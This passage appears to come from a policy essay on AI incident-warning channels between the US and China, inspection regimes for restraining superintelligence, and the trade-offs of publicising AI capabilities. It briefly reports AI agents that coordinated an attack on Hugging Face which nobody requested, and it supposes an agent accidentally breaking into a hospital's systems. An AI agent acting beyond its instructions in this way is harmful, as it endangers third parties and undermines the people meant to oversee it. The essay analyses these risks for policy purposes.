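The incident channel depends on companies first telling their own governments what has happened. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies don't yet provide enough information for it to work. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has stricter rules but divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

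Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the company has an 80 percent chance of noticing, then a 50 percent chance of telling Washington, and Washington has a 50 percent chance of telling Beijing, a warning arrives 20 percent of the time. If no warning comes, Beijing should still put the chance of an accident at 44 percent. If warnings of accidents arrived 90 percent of the time, the same silence would lower that to 9 percent. A reliable warning channel therefore makes silence much more suspicious, which is dangerous if the company hasn't noticed the break-in.

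A private warning wouldn't be enough either, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Beijing would want evidence. Evaluators could supply it, but METR's report on Hugging Face came out more than six weeks after the attack. The warning would have to persuade Beijing to wait for an investigation that both governments trusted.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September also commits them to outside auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and as Lee and Hedlin note, it does not require companies to report problems to regulators. The audits also will not reassure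 China if their findings are shared only within the United States.

### Proving restraint without revealing secrets

If the United States and China ever agree to hold back superintelligence, each will want proof that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman describe an obstacle to this, drawing on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on arms control. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps the inspecting state attack or copy it. If no inspection can meet both conditions, the two states may prefer an arms race.

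Weapons are easier to inspect when they look different from civilian equipment, and inspections reveal less when the weapons are kept apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, because the same model can write software for a bank or help to plan an attack, and companies and armies use AI almost everywhere.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to control than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see. Counting these would reveal little that rivals didn't already know. Governments could also avoid running military AI in the same buildings, so that inspectors would learn less about the armed forces. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could catch some of what satellites miss.

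This seems too optimistic. Companies train their most advanced general systems partly to sell them, so a forbidden project might look much like an ordinary commercial one. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but to find out what a developer is training there, an inspector would probably need access to code or records that would be valuable to a rival. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or achieve the same results with less computing power.

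They reply that inspection doesn't have to be perfect, because both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two values, which would contradict the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least about 11 percent confident that its rival will too.

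That threshold is very sensitive to what happens to a state that holds back alone and to what its rival gains. The next table varies only those two values.

| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −10 | 58% |
| 9 | −10 | 92% |

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst outcomes. The last two rows fit that assumption better than the first. A state that feared this outcome would need strong evidence of its rival's restraint, and would probably have to accept more intrusive inspection to get it.

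### For and against broad publicity

In a 2024 *Time* article, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that AI companies should tell the public when they first observe major new capabilities in their systems. The two disagree about how dangerous AI is, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive. Their proposal would let outsiders examine a dangerous development before a company released it, while there might still be time to change course.

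Private disclosure can fail when the people who receive the information care more about winning the AI race than about its risks. Trump had access to far more information about AI than the public did, and he still dismissed the warnings. Voters, legislators and independent scientists can press a government to act, but only if they know there is a problem. Katzke and Futerman add that a secret race to superintelligence could give a few people enormous power without any public debate. Rendall and colleagues fear that racing encourages secrecy, which would make that debate harder.

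The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Sharing scientific advances and source code helps competitors catch up, and a developer with a close rival has less time to spend on safety. Publicity about capabilities can also make a race seem closer than it is, as the reaction to DeepSeek's costs did. Katzke and Futerman describe a more extreme danger, that a state might attack its rival's data centres if it could see that the rival was about to build a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would normally take that risk, but think an attack more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

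Bostrom thought some kinds of openness desirable, such as letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by sharing information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on controlling AI in the same way, since this would make a rival's systems safer and signal that the sender wants to avoid a race.

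It is hard to publish news of an AI accident without also revealing what the AI can do. The reports on Hugging Face were a warning to both countries that AI agents could coordinate an attack nobody had asked for, but they also showed every government that OpenAI's agents were capable of one.
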